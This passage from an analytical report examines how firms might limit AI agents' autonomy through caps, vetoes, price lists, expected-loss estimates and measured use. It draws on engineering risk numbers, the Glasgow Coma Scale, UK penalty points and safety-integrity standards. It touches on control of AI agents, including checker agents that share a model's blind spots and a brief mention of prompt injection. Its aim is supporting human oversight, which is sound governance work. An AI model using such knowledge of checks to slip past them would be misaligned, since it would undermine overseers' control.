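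The Alliance sensibly notes that two vendors with the same overall score can have very different "risk shapes" and advises reviewers to keep all four scores. It recommends the method for comparing unlike systems, approving harmless pilots quickly, and giving firms and regulators a common language. These benefits are real, and most come from asking every vendor the same four questions and then naming a tier. A budget that added up the multiplied scores would lose the four separate scores and would count the intranet agent as equal to eighteen tools that suggest marketing copy, each of which scores 1 in the Alliance's other example.

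### The engineers' risk priority number

Engineers have been multiplying ranks for much longer. In failure mode and effects analysis, as Quality Digest describes it, they list the ways a product or process could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how likely it is, and how hard it is to detect in advance. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and work on the failure with the highest number first.

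Bowles criticised this practice in 2003 and again in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005). He objected that the method treats ordinal ranks as quantities, that its scale has gaps, that very different failures can get the same number, and that small changes in a rating have very uneven effects.

All four are easy to reproduce. A rare brake failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection would have a risk priority number of 60. So would a rattle that affects nearly every car, rated 2, 10 and 3. Raising the rattle's severity rating by one point adds 30 to its number, but raising the brake failure's from 9 to 10 adds only 6. The numbers run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values can occur, and none lies between 900 and 1,000. Recoding the top severity rating as 20 would leave every failure in the same order of severity but double the brake failure's number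 to 120.

In 2019, the US and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA replaced the product of the ratings in their joint handbook with a lookup table that gives each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action. The people who write such a table can put every failure that might kill someone near the top, however rare it is, without having to say how many points of detection are worth one point of severity.

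The same approach would suit the Alliance's four scores, which have only 81 combinations. A committee wouldn't have to discuss all of them, because if it decides that four medium scores make a system high-risk, every system that scores medium or higher on all four must be high-risk too. The committee would still have to defend its choices, and two firms could fill in the table differently. But anyone who disagreed could point to a particular entry, which is easier than arguing about whether to multiply the scores.

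Bowles conceded that the old method is well documented and easy to apply, and it also needs little data. According to PTC's software manual *Criticality Analysis*, analysts use qualitative methods when they have no failure rates, and its list of methods includes risk priority numbers. This explains why risk priority numbers appeal to a firm with new agents and no loss records, although a lookup table doesn't need failure rates either.

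### The Glasgow Coma Scale

In medicine, the Glasgow Coma Scale is a sum of ranks that researchers have checked against outcomes many times. A clinician rates a patient's eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, then adds the ratings. The total runs from 3, for no response, to 15. Ambulance crews use it to decide where to take injured patients, and doctors use it to predict who will survive.

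The three Glasgow Coma Scale ratings have 120 combinations but only 13 possible totals. A patient with a total of 4 might only open their eyes in response to pain, only make a sound, or only move slightly. *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score* (2003) compared the total with its three parts in records of 204,181 trauma patients. Relias Media's *Glasgow*, a commentary on the study, reports that different combinations with the same total often had very different death rates. The study's main conclusion, stated in its subtitle, is that the movement rating alone is a better predictor than the total.

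A later national study of trauma patients, *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores*, found that the totals could reliably separate only three broad groups, such as mild, moderate and severe. Its re-scored version of the scale also suggests that the steps are uneven. Among patients whose worst injury was to the head, 63.5% of those with no response died, compared with 53.8% of those one step higher, who showed some movement. For abdominal injuries, the figures were 71.5% and 31.3%. The researchers urge extreme caution in interpreting death rates for single scores, so the exact sizes may not hold. If the pattern is real, the same one-point step goes with a death rate about 10 percentage points lower for head injuries and 40 points lower for abdominal injuries.

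The total still works as a rough guide. *Ambulance patients with altered level of consciousness* followed patients in northern Denmark from 2017 to 2021 and recorded how many died within 48 hours of the emergency call:

| First total | Died within 48 hours |
|---|---|
| 14 | 2.1% |
| 9–13 | 6.7% |
| 4–8 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 41.1% |

Deaths rise at every step down the table, so a crew that treats a lower total as more urgent will usually be right. The largest jump is between the last two rows, where patients' totals can differ by only one point (4 and 3). Someone who added up the totals of all the patients in a ward would miss that jump.

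It is less clear that the total is worth calculating. *A comparison of the Glasgow Coma Scale score* tested each of the three ratings, and two simplified scores with only three points each, on four outcomes of brain injury. All five separated patients with and without the outcome nearly as well as the total did, with a median difference of 3.0% and none larger than 9%. We would expect this from Dawes's defence of simple sums, because the three ratings tend to rise and fall together. The total also takes time to calculate when a crew has to decide fast, according to *Those who speak survive*. Experienced staff apply the scale fairly reliably, but studies have found raters who disagree and doctors who don't know it well.

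These studies were possible because hospitals record both the ratings and the deaths. None of the three scores for AI agents comes with a comparable test. Liu and colleagues offer illustrative profiles, the Cloud Security Alliance gives two hypothetical examples, and OWASP calls its value for strong safeguards provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work. A firm that wants to use one of the scores could start collecting evidence by recording each agent's incidents next to its separate ranks. If it kept only the total, it could not check whether one rank predicts incidents about as well as all of them together, as happened with the movement rating.

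## Running a budget on ranks or declared prices

A rule can limit a portfolio using levels that are only ranks, as long as it compares levels and counts grants without adding across levels.

### Four rules that use only the order

A firm can combine four rules of this kind, which range from loose to strict, because each stops something the looser ones allow.

The loosest way to run a budget on ranks is to set a ceiling on the autonomy level. In ExxonMobil's version, the ceiling depends on the system's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* expects most applications to run at A1 to A3 and asks for much stronger justification at A4 and A5. The permitted level can also change below the ceiling. A system that repairs sensor data could start at A2, where it only recommends repairs, move up to A3 as the firm gets better at undoing them, and move back down if conditions change.

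*Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) allows an exception to its ceiling. Its levels run from 0, where an agent only observes, to 4, where it carries out high-impact work. Level 4 is open only to an enterprise that explicitly accepts the risk, monitors the agent continuously and has strong ways to roll back its actions. Neither kind of ceiling limits the number of agents, so a firm could run two hundred at level 4, each with its own signed acceptance of risk.

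A cap on the number of grants at or above each level limits accumulation. Each cap has to include the higher levels, because if a cap counted only grants at level 4, a manager could free a place by raising one of them to level 5.

One cap is rarely enough. Silber and Yalonetzky (2021), in *Measuring welfare, inequality and poverty with ordinal variables*, describe a similar problem with poverty figures based on ranked categories, such as types of sanitation. If the public judges a policymaker by the share of people below a single line, the policymaker has a reason to help those just below it, and progress among the very poorest may not show up. In the same way, if a firm's only cap is on grants at level 4 or above, a level-5 grant counts the same as a level-4 grant, and lowering a grant from level 3 to level 2 frees no room under the cap. Counting the grants at or above each level avoids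 this. Silber and Yalonetzky think this approach works well only with few categories and comparisons, but a five-level scheme needs at most five counts.

A veto on named combinations of grants can reject a portfolio of only two. Meta's Rule of Two is such a veto. It makes limited use of autonomy levels, since an agent with all three risky properties may still work under supervision. A firm using Feng and colleagues' user-role scheme could write this as "an agent with all three properties may not send anything out of the firm at level 5".

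Software could enforce part of such a veto. Meta suggests that each tool declare which of the three properties it involves, so that a developer can tell whether an action will succeed, fail or need approval. An agent may also switch to a different combination of properties partway through a session if it cannot switch back. For example, it could browse the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

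The strictest rule requires a fresh review of the whole portfolio whenever the new portfolio dominates the last one approved. Every added grant or raised level triggers this review, so someone has to consider the fortieth grant together with the other thirty-nine.

This rule misses some changes that raise some levels and lower others. Suppose reviewers approved four grants at level 3, and a manager replaces them with grants at levels 5, 5, 1 and 1. Neither portfolio dominates the other, so the change goes through without a review. *Betting on Bets* (2026), a statistics paper, describes the same limitation for probability distributions, which dominance cannot rank if their cumulative curves cross.

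It is safer to require a review of every change unless the approved portfolio dominates the new one, in which case the new one is no larger under any coding.

Even then, the comparison covers only levels, so the firm still has to review each new grant separately.

### Six, two and none

Suppose a firm allows at most six grants at level 3 or above, two at level 4 or above, and none at level 5. The last column of the table shows the level points under the usual coding.

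| Levels in the portfolio | At level 3 or above (cap 6) | At level 4 or above (cap 2) | At level 5 (cap 0) | Result | Level points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Passes | 12 |
| 4, 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Passes | 14 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Fails | 12 |

A budget of 12 level points would do the opposite for the last two portfolios, allowing 5, 5, 1, 1 and rejecting 4, 4, 3, 3. Of the 70 possible mixes of four grants, the caps allow 31 and the 12-point budget allows 39, but the results differ for 14 mixes. Three of these pass the caps but total 13 or 14 points. The other eleven fit the budget but fail the caps, and each includes at least one level 5 grant.

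If the firm renumbers its levels as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the three portfolios become (4, 4, 4, 4), (8, 8, 4, 4) and (16, 16, 1, 1). The caps become six grants at 4 or above, two at 8 or above, and none at 16. The counts in the table stay the same, so the results do too. This holds for any renumbering that keeps the order, because a count depends only on whether each grant is at or above a given level. The first and last portfolios in the table are the earlier A and B, whose order by point total reversed when the coding changed.

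If the firm renumbers its levels, it has to renumber the caps too. Suppose it adds a level between 3 and 4 for agents whose actions a clerk can veto, but leaves "two at level 4 or above" in the rulebook. The cap will then include agents that it used to exclude. Describing the caps in words prevents this. In the user-role scheme, "two at level 4 or above" would become "two agents whose users only approve or observe".

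These caps can also be read as a dominance rule. The portfolio 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 has exactly six grants at level 3 or above and two at level 4 or above, so setting the caps is like approving that portfolio in advance, along with any number of grants at levels 1 and 2, and letting managers fill it as they like. This may work better than a review after every small increase, which could easily become a formality.

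### What the caps cost

The caps don't allow managers to trade between levels. A department with only three level-4 grants fails, while one with two level-4 grants and four level-3 grants passes. The first department can't get its third level-4 grant approved by giving up any number of level-3 grants. The firm may want this restriction for payments that nobody can recover. In other cases, the caps will block a swap that managers and reviewers would both prefer.

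Neither of these two portfolios dominates the other, so the caps admit one of them only because the firm drew the line there.

A firm can rank more pairs if it states a principle about the steps. Silber and Yalonetzky review such principles for poverty. A mild one gives more weight to moving a person up from the worst category than to moving someone else up one category from the next worst. An extreme one gives the first move more weight than any improvement for the person in the next-worst category. They treat these principles as ethical judgements, since ordinal data can't establish them.

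For autonomy, the mild principle is the earlier assumption that no step is smaller than the one below it. That assumption is enough to rank 5, 5, 1, 1 against 3, 3, 3, 3, but not against 4, 4, 3, 3. The extreme principle would be that raising a grant by one level always adds more than a new grant at its old level would. Each level then counts for more than twice the level below, so one level-5 grant outweighs two level-4 grants, and 5, 5, 1, 1 is larger than 4, 4, 3, 3. Few firms would accept the extreme principle for every kind of task, but some might accept it for the step that removes a clerk's approval.

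Someone also has to justify each cap. A cap of two could reflect how many people can take over when an agent fails. The cap of six would need its own reason, and a firm with no reason for either cap has guessed two numbers instead of the one a points budget would have needed. The caps are at least easier to discuss than a budget of 12 points, because a committee can picture two agents that work with little involvement from a clerk.

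Finally, the caps still depend on a fixed rule for what counts as one grant. If the firm enters "handle invoices" as three level-4 tasks instead of one, it exceeds the cap of two without changing what the agent may do.

### Points as a price list

A defender of level points can reply that they were meant as a declared price list, not a measurement. The firm announces how many points a grant at each level requires, gives managers a fixed number of points, and lets them choose. *Beyond Code Generation* similarly describes the weights in its own budget as organisational policy and "not universal constants".

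This is a good reply because a price can be unwise or unfair but not false. The test for meaningful statements therefore doesn't count against a rule that only sets a price for each grant.

Penalty points on UK driving licences work this way. *Penalty points (endorsements)*, the government's official list, uses a scale from 1 to 11. These are some of its prices:

| Offence | Points |
|---|---|
| Play street offences | 2 |
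| Failing to comply with traffic lights | 3 |
| Using a vehicle with defective tyres | 3 |
| Exceeding the speed limit on a public road | 3 to 6 |
| Driving while disqualified by a court | 6 |
| Driving without insurance | 6 to 8 |
| Failing to stop after an accident | 5 to 10 |
| Being in charge of a vehicle while over the alcohol limit | 10 |
| Motor racing on the highway | 3 to 11 |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | 3 to 11 |

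A court can disqualify a driver who reaches 12 or more points within three years, under a rule known as "totting up". Running two red lights, at 3 points each, adds as many points as driving while disqualified, and running four reaches the threshold. The rule works even if nobody believes that two red lights are as dangerous as one disqualified driver. A driver with 9 points is not necessarily three times as dangerous as one with 3, because the points are declared prices, not measurements of danger.

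Under section 28 of the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*, a driver who commits several offences on the same occasion normally gets only the highest number of penalty points that any one of them would carry. A driver who runs a red light while uninsured would usually get 6 to 8 points, not the 9 to 11 that adding would give. The court may decide otherwise, but it has to state its reasons in open court.

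A firm could borrow this rule and count only the highest-level grant in each workflow. "Handle invoices" would then use 4 points whether the firm entered it as one level-4 task or three, so managers would gain nothing from vague entries. But further permissions at or below the highest level would use no points. A reviewer with the court's power to add the points together, and the same duty to explain why, could deal with the worst cases.

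Disqualification for the gravest driving offences doesn't depend on the points total. Causing death by dangerous driving has the same range of points as racing, so points can't be the law's main way of distinguishing the two. According to the Sentencing Council's *Obligatory disqualification*, guidance for courts in England and Wales, some offences carry a ban of at least 12 months regardless of points. After a conviction for dangerous driving, the court must also disqualify the driver until they pass an extended test. A firm that copied only the points would leave out the part of the system that handles the worst cases, so it would need ceilings and vetoes alongside its declared prices.

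### What a price list must answer for

Someone who can be held to account should set the prices. The points for driving offences are in a schedule to the Act, and a minister can change them by order only after both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft. A firm can use a simpler process, but it should name the committee that sets its prices, record the committee's reasons, and keep the managers who spend the points from setting the prices.

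A price list also changes behaviour, sometimes in unintended ways. New drivers who get six points within two years of passing their test lose their licence and must pass another test to get it back. Some therefore have a reason to ask the court for a ban instead of points, since a ban would spare them the new test. The Sentencing Council calls this generally inappropriate because it would get around what Parliament clearly intended. It also says courts should usually impose points on repeat offenders near the 12-point threshold, because a short ban instead could save them from the totting-up ban, which is normally at least six months.

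Exceptions create incentives too. A driver who reaches 12 points can avoid or shorten the ban by proving exceptional hardship, normally with sworn evidence, but losing a job isn't enough in itself. The Sentencing Council observes that almost every ban causes hardship, which is part of how it deters people. Managers whose projects don't fit the budget will make similar pleas to their firm, and the budget won't limit much if a delayed project is enough for an exception.

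Finally, someone has to check the prices against outcomes, which can take even a government a long time. TransportXtra's *New powers and penalties to tackle ghost plates* reports that the framework for motoring offences hasn't changed substantially since 1988, and that the current review aims to match penalties to the harm that offences cause. The Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026) asks for views on offences ranging from drink driving to illegal number plates. The department wants to focus on those that contribute most to deaths and serious injuries.

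Such a review can find an offence that carries no points even though it directly affects who survives a crash. A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt currently faces a fine but no points, according to the law firm JMW's *Proposed Changes to Multiple Motoring Offences*, and the government has proposed 3 points. The consultation closed on May 11, 2026, according to London Business News' *Police could seize cars instantly in war on cloned plates*. The government is still analysing the responses, and new penalties would need changes in the law.

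Drivers get points after an offence, and the government can check its list against decades of crash records. A firm, by contrast, charges for a grant before anything has gone wrong, so its first prices will be guesses. It can improve them only if it records incidents and near misses by level and type of task, and sets a date to review the prices.

### When nobody chose the prices

If a firm uses its level numbers as prices, probably no one chose those prices. Whoever designed the scheme numbered the levels to put them in order. Charging 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points for them also sets the price of each step up at one point, which is a separate decision.

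Budgeting by rank can have odd consequences. In the user-role scheme, raising an existing agent from level 4 to level 5 removes the user's approval and uses one point. A new agent at level 4, whose user still approves its important actions, uses four. A manager with four points left could therefore add one supervised agent or remove the approvals from four existing ones. If levels 1 to 5 were instead priced at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points, removing the approvals from one agent would use 8 points, the same as adding a supervised agent. Neither exchange rate can be correct in the way a measurement can, but a committee that compared them would probably find one more sensible than the other.

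The official list of driving offences puts codes and penalty points in separate columns. Exceeding the speed limit on a public road has the code SP30 and carries 3 to 6 points, so the 30 is part of a label and does not set the penalty. For someone who helps another person commit an offence, the last digit of the code changes from 0 to 2, but the points stay the same.

Autonomy levels are easier to confuse with prices because they are small numbers in a meaningful order. A firm can avoid the confusion by calling its levels A to E and giving the prices their own column in the register. The committee then has to set a price for each level, and can test its choices with swaps like the one between the new supervised agent and the removed approvals. If it considers those swaps and still chooses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the equal steps are its policy, and anyone who disagrees can ask the committee for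 its reasons.

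## Converting levels into a quantity that can be added

A firm can assign a number to each level without measuring anything. But if it wants the total to measure something, such as the money it is likely to lose or the amount of work it has handed to machines, it needs a quantity with a unit. It can use that quantity instead of the levels, or assign an amount of it to each level.

### Expected loss

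The most direct replacement is expected loss, the average amount a grant would lose per month over a long period:

expected loss = actions per month × undetected error rate × loss per error

The undetected error rate is the share of actions that go wrong without anyone stopping the error in time.

Suppose one agent sends parcel-tracking updates to customers at level 5 of the user-role scheme, and another orders factory parts at level 3.

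| | Tracking updates | Parts orders |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | 5 | 3 |
| Actions per month | 200 | 20 |
| Undetected error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Loss per error | $50 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $1 | $4,000 |

The tracking agent accounts for five of the portfolio's eight level points but only 0.025% of its expected loss. Assigning different numbers to the levels can't correct this, because any numbering that keeps their order gives the tracking agent more points than the ordering agent.

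Expected losses can be added even when errors tend to happen together, as long as the firm estimates each grant's loss with the other grants in force, since grants can affect one another. Unlike a count of grants, the total stays the same when the firm splits "order parts" into three tasks, provided it counts each error once. The total also reflects how often the agent uses a grant, which a count does not. If the agent places ten times as many orders at the same error rate, its expected loss from ordering is ten times as high.

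The autonomy level still matters, because a person who checks the agent's work lowers the undetected error rate. Suppose the person the ordering agent consults catches nine errors in ten. Removing that person would raise the undetected error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 and the expected loss from $4,000 to $40,000, an increase of $36,000. If a similar check on another agent left an expected loss of $1, removing it would add only $9. Removing the check multiplies both losses by ten, so no fixed number of points for that step could be right for both grants.

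### Rare and novel harms

An expected loss of $4,000 a month is a long-run average. With 20 orders a month and, on average, one error in every 200 orders, the firm would lose nothing in most months and $40,000 about once every ten months.

The firm also can't read the undetected error rate from its logs, because nobody has marked those errors, so someone has to recheck a sample of past actions. If a sample of n actions contains no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the tracking agent's rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 checked actions without an error. At 200 actions a month, the agent would take twelve and a half years to perform that many. The firm will probably have changed the model several times by then, and each change can alter the error rate.

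Rare harms can also outweigh everything the firm has measured. Suppose each tracking update has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the customer database, which would cost $100 million. That risk adds $20,000 a month to a grant that seemed to cost $1. If the chance is one in 100 million, it adds only $200. The agent would send 24,000 updates in ten years, most likely without a leak in either case, so the firm could hardly use its own records to choose between the two figures.

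A novel harm has no cost estimate, not even a disputed one. A firm that listed its possible errors before anyone had described prompt injection would have left it out, so the formula would have counted its cost as zero.

The average also doesn't show whether losses arrive together. Suppose a hundred agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of losing $10,000. Their combined expected loss is $1,000 a month whether they fail separately or a single fault in a shared model makes them all fail at once. But in the second case, the firm has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing $1 million. A firm that couldn't survive that loss needs a separate limit on how much it could lose at once.

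Expected loss works best for errors that are minor and frequent enough to count, such as wrong refunds or misdirected mail. For severe harms, the firm would do better to report a range and keep the vetoes and ceilings that don't depend on knowing the probability.

### Weighting tasks by the work they take

A different approach measures how much work the machines do. Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998), in *A quantitative measure for degree of automation*, divided a system's operation into tasks and gave each task a weight. The degree of automation is the total weight of the automated tasks divided by the total weight of all tasks:

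D = (t₁w₁ + t₂w₂ + … + tₙwₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, and tᵢ is 1 if a machine does the task and 0 if a person does it. The result runs from 0 for fully manual work to 1 for full automation. This version appears in the TU Delft course slides *Cyber Ergonomics Degree of Automation*.

*Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid* (Haass, Warrender and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways to weight tasks: by their effect on the system's performance, by the mainly physical demands they make on people, and by the mental workload people perceive. The same system can therefore have three different degrees of automation, depending on which weights are used.

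The choice of weights matters a lot for an agent whose work a person approves. Suppose a reply to a customer takes four minutes to write and one minute to check. If the agent writes the reply and a clerk checks it, weighting the tasks by time gives a degree of automation of 0.8. If the agent also does the check, the degree rises to 1. The increase is small because checking takes little time, but the clerk may have been the only protection against a bad reply. Weights based on performance could make the check count for more, but the firm would need evidence of how many errors the clerk catches.

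### What the experiments measured

In *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, Wei and Wieringa report that their earlier work with Macwan found a straight-line relation between the degree of automation and operators' mental load, and a curved relation between the degree of automation and performance.

Their follow-up experiment used a simulated system of twelve connected parts, each of which could run automatically or under manual control. Six students had to bring the parts to their target values and hold them there. Before any automation failed, performance was 7.60 out of 10 at a degree of automation of about 0.17 and 8.89 at 0.53, but no higher at 0.85. Equal increases in automation therefore didn't bring equal gains, at least for this task.

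In four of the six sessions, part of the automation stopped halfway through. The students knew beforehand when this would happen and which parts they would have to take over. In one session, the degree of automation dropped from 0.85 to 0.17. The students' average rating of their mental load rose from about 30 before the failure to an estimated 98 in the three minutes after it, then fell to 78 by the end. When they worked at 0.17 from the start of a session, they rated the load at 73 in the first six minutes. Performance was also worse after the failures, and the signs of later recovery were not statistically significant.

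The same degree of automation can therefore come with a very different burden when people have just had to take over. This matters to a firm that expects its clerks to step in when an agent fails. However, the study is small, and Wei and Wieringa say they did not consider system safety. The study offers no evidence that an extra tenth on their scale adds a fixed amount of risk.

A firm also cannot add the degrees of automation of different systems. Two departments that have each automated 80% of their work have not automated 160% between them. But the firm can add the amounts of automated work if it measured them in the same unit. If one department's agents do 80 hours of work a week and the other's do 8, the total is 88 hours. A limit on those hours would help a firm make sure its staff could take the work back during an outage. It would be a poor limit on losses because, like a count of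 grants, it doesn't account for what is at stake in the work.

### Counting actions in a log

Finding good weights takes a lot of work. Haass and colleagues surveyed the research citing the degree-of-automation method and found no reported values for systems in use, and only a few for simulations. They proposed measuring the share of logged actions that machines perform. This measure needs neither task weights nor a full analysis of the work.

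They tried this on 31 days of control-room logs from an electricity company in the northeastern United States. They searched for words that identified machine and operator actions, then calculated the machines' share in a moving ten-minute window. The share stayed high for several days and began to swing sharply when a snowstorm hit on the ninth day. Automatic equipment was isolating faults while operators worked to restore power.

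A fixed autonomy level would not have shown those swings. But the logs didn't let Haass and colleagues measure automation in gathering information or selecting decisions. The logs also didn't record how long each action lasted, so the researchers had to assume five minutes for every one.

A firm could calculate the same share for an AI agent, but the result would depend on how the software divides its work. If paying an invoice takes twenty tool calls and one approval from a clerk, machines perform 20 of 21 actions, or 95%. If a new version of the accounting tool does the job in four calls, their share falls to 80%, although the agent's and the clerk's responsibilities have not changed.

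### Asking experts to compare levels

Engineers have faced a similar problem with technology readiness levels, which rank the maturity of a technology in nine steps. The top level is for a system that has worked successfully in real missions. NASA and the US Department of Defense use the levels to manage projects, and engineers have also put the numbers into estimates of cost and risk.

Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, objected that technology readiness levels are ordinal, so averaging them or doing other arithmetic on them introduces errors. For example, a spacecraft with components at levels 9 and 3 has the same average as one with two components at level 6, even though the first may have to wait for an untested part.

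Conrow used the analytic hierarchy process to estimate numbers with meaningful distances between them. People compare items two at a time and judge how many times more of some property one has than the other. A calculation then finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons.

Suppose a reviewer compares the expected losses of the three-level email agent at each level. The reviewer judges the loss at level 2 to be twice that at level 1, and the loss at level 3 to be three times that at level 2 and eight times that at level 1. These answers conflict slightly, because the first two imply that the last ratio should be six. The method gives weights of about 1, 2.2 and 7.3, which preserve the order of the levels but space them very unevenly.

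This is better than assuming equal steps, because someone has at least considered their sizes. The calculation can also reveal badly inconsistent answers, but it can't show that consistent ones are correct. Whether the answers can be tested depends on the question. A firm can check answers to "How much more would you expect to lose?" against later losses, but it has no such check for "How much more autonomous is it?" unless it has already chosen a unit of autonomy.

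The weights may not transfer to other work either, since a clerk's approval matters more for some tasks than others. Fahimian and Behdinan criticize arithmetic on readiness levels for the same reason as Conrow. They calculated coefficients for seven NASA aeronautic technologies, using a measurable criterion for the comparisons. A firm could likewise compare levels separately for each type of task, using audited losses where it has them. Without such evidence, the judged weights are better described as values the firm has chosen.

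### Levels that stand for failure rates

Some safety standards tie their levels to probabilities. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels for equipment such as automatic shutdown systems. A higher level means a lower permitted chance of failure.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or continuous use |
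|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level in IEC 61508 lowers the permitted failure rate tenfold, so the level numbers behave roughly like logarithms, which count how many times a quantity has been multiplied or divided by ten. The standard also sets requirements for design and development, so a low measured failure rate isn't enough to reach a level.

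ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has a rule that looks like adding levels. Its integrity levels run from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Below A is a category called QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. If two sufficiently independent parts of a car can each prevent the same danger, the manufacturer may divide one strict requirement between them:

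| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, every permitted pair adds up to the number for the original requirement.

Logarithms explain why this can make sense. Suppose each of two independent barriers fails one time in 100, and an accident happens only if both fail. The chance of an accident is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding their powers of ten:

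10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴

The match with ISO 26262 is only approximate. Its targets for random hardware failures are 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and 10⁻⁷ at both B and C, so the levels aren't evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Those targets still apply in full after a manufacturer divides a requirement. The division rule mostly relaxes the measures against design mistakes, for which nobody has a reliable failure rate. IEC 61508 is stricter about such mistakes, since combining two independent elements can raise their capability rating by at most one level.

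### Barriers multiply, grants accumulate

Each grant in a portfolio gives an agent another chance to cause a loss. The firm suffers a loss if any grant fails, because grants don't usually act as barriers against the same accident.

| | Two independent barriers | Two independent grants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss occurs if | Both fail | At least one fails |
| Combined chance, if each fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |

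When failures are rare, the chance that at least one grant causes a loss is close to the sum of each grant's separate chance, so the firm should add the probabilities. If it added their logarithms, it would be calculating the chance that every grant fails, which gets smaller with each new grant.

A firm could still sort its grants into logarithmic loss classes. Class 1 might cover expected losses up to $10 a month, class 2 up to $100, class 3 up to $1,000 and class 4 up to $10,000. But the firm would have to convert the classes back to dollars before adding them. The class numbers of twelve class-1 grants add up to 12, and so do those of three class-4 grants, but the first group has a combined expected loss of at most $120 a month, while the second could reach $30,000.

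Adding the upper limits gives a cautious total, although it may be about ten times too high. The method also requires estimating each grant's loss, at least to the nearest power of ten. The classes rank losses, not supervision, so the register needs separate columns for loss class and autonomy level. For example, an agent that sends tracking updates on its own could be in class 1, while an agent that orders parts after consulting a person could be in class 4.

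### Is the second check independent?

The rule for barriers can work for an agent's safeguards, such as a second agent that checks each payment before it leaves the firm. If each agent misses one bad invoice in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, one in 10,000 should get past both.

Critics of this kind of calculation object that people often assume barriers fail independently without testing whether they do. Two barriers may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a misunderstanding in the specification. Suppose each barrier fails once in 100 uses, but one failure in ten has a cause that disables both. Shared causes alone then make both barriers fail together once in 1,000 uses, ten times the rate of 1 in 10,000 expected if they failed independently.

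Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In 1986 the software researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. Over a million test cases, several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to analyse failures with shared causes before they divide a requirement. A firm could do something similar by giving both its agents the same 100,000 bad invoices. If each misses 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, about 10 should get past both. If 500 do, the second agent is catching only half of what the first one misses. Such overlap is quite likely if both agents use the same model, because a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the other. Even a good result applies only to the kinds of forgery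 tested.

### Measured use

A firm can also measure what its agents do without converting their levels. Anthropic studied agent use with data from late 2025 and early 2026, examining its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of nearly a million tool calls from its API customers.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

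Run time is measured in minutes, so a firm could add up how long its agents run without human input. But Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A firm that switched to a model twice as fast could halve its total without restricting any agent. Several agents working in parallel can also shorten the time a task takes, and people may give agents harder tasks, which take longer.

The rate of automatic approval is closer to what autonomy levels rank. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of its turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

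Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems, so not every automatic approval is a loss of control. Watching this way may be safe for code that people can test before release. It works less well for a payment that nobody can recover, because stopping the agent after the money has gone is too late.

Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people and reported that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. Those hours measure use, and a person may be closely involved during much of that time.

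Some figures in Anthropic's earlier study describe individual actions. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, seemed irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls from limited context and often labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share may be lower than 73%. Some calls may also have been tests with no real consequences.

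Anthropic had Claude score autonomy and risk from 1 to 10 as well. These are averages for four groups of similar actions:

| Actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic chose groups with especially high scores for autonomy or risk, so the table can't show how the two are related in general. It does show that a group can score high on one and low on the other. Anthropic treats the scores as suitable for comparisons, not as precise measurements, so adding them would raise the same problem as adding level points.

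Unlike autonomy levels, counts of actions can be added. A firm could count the irreversible actions that each agent takes per month without a person's approval, then add the counts. The total would be one of the three factors in the expected loss from those actions. The firm would still need an audit to estimate the error rate, and someone who knows the work to estimate the loss from each error.
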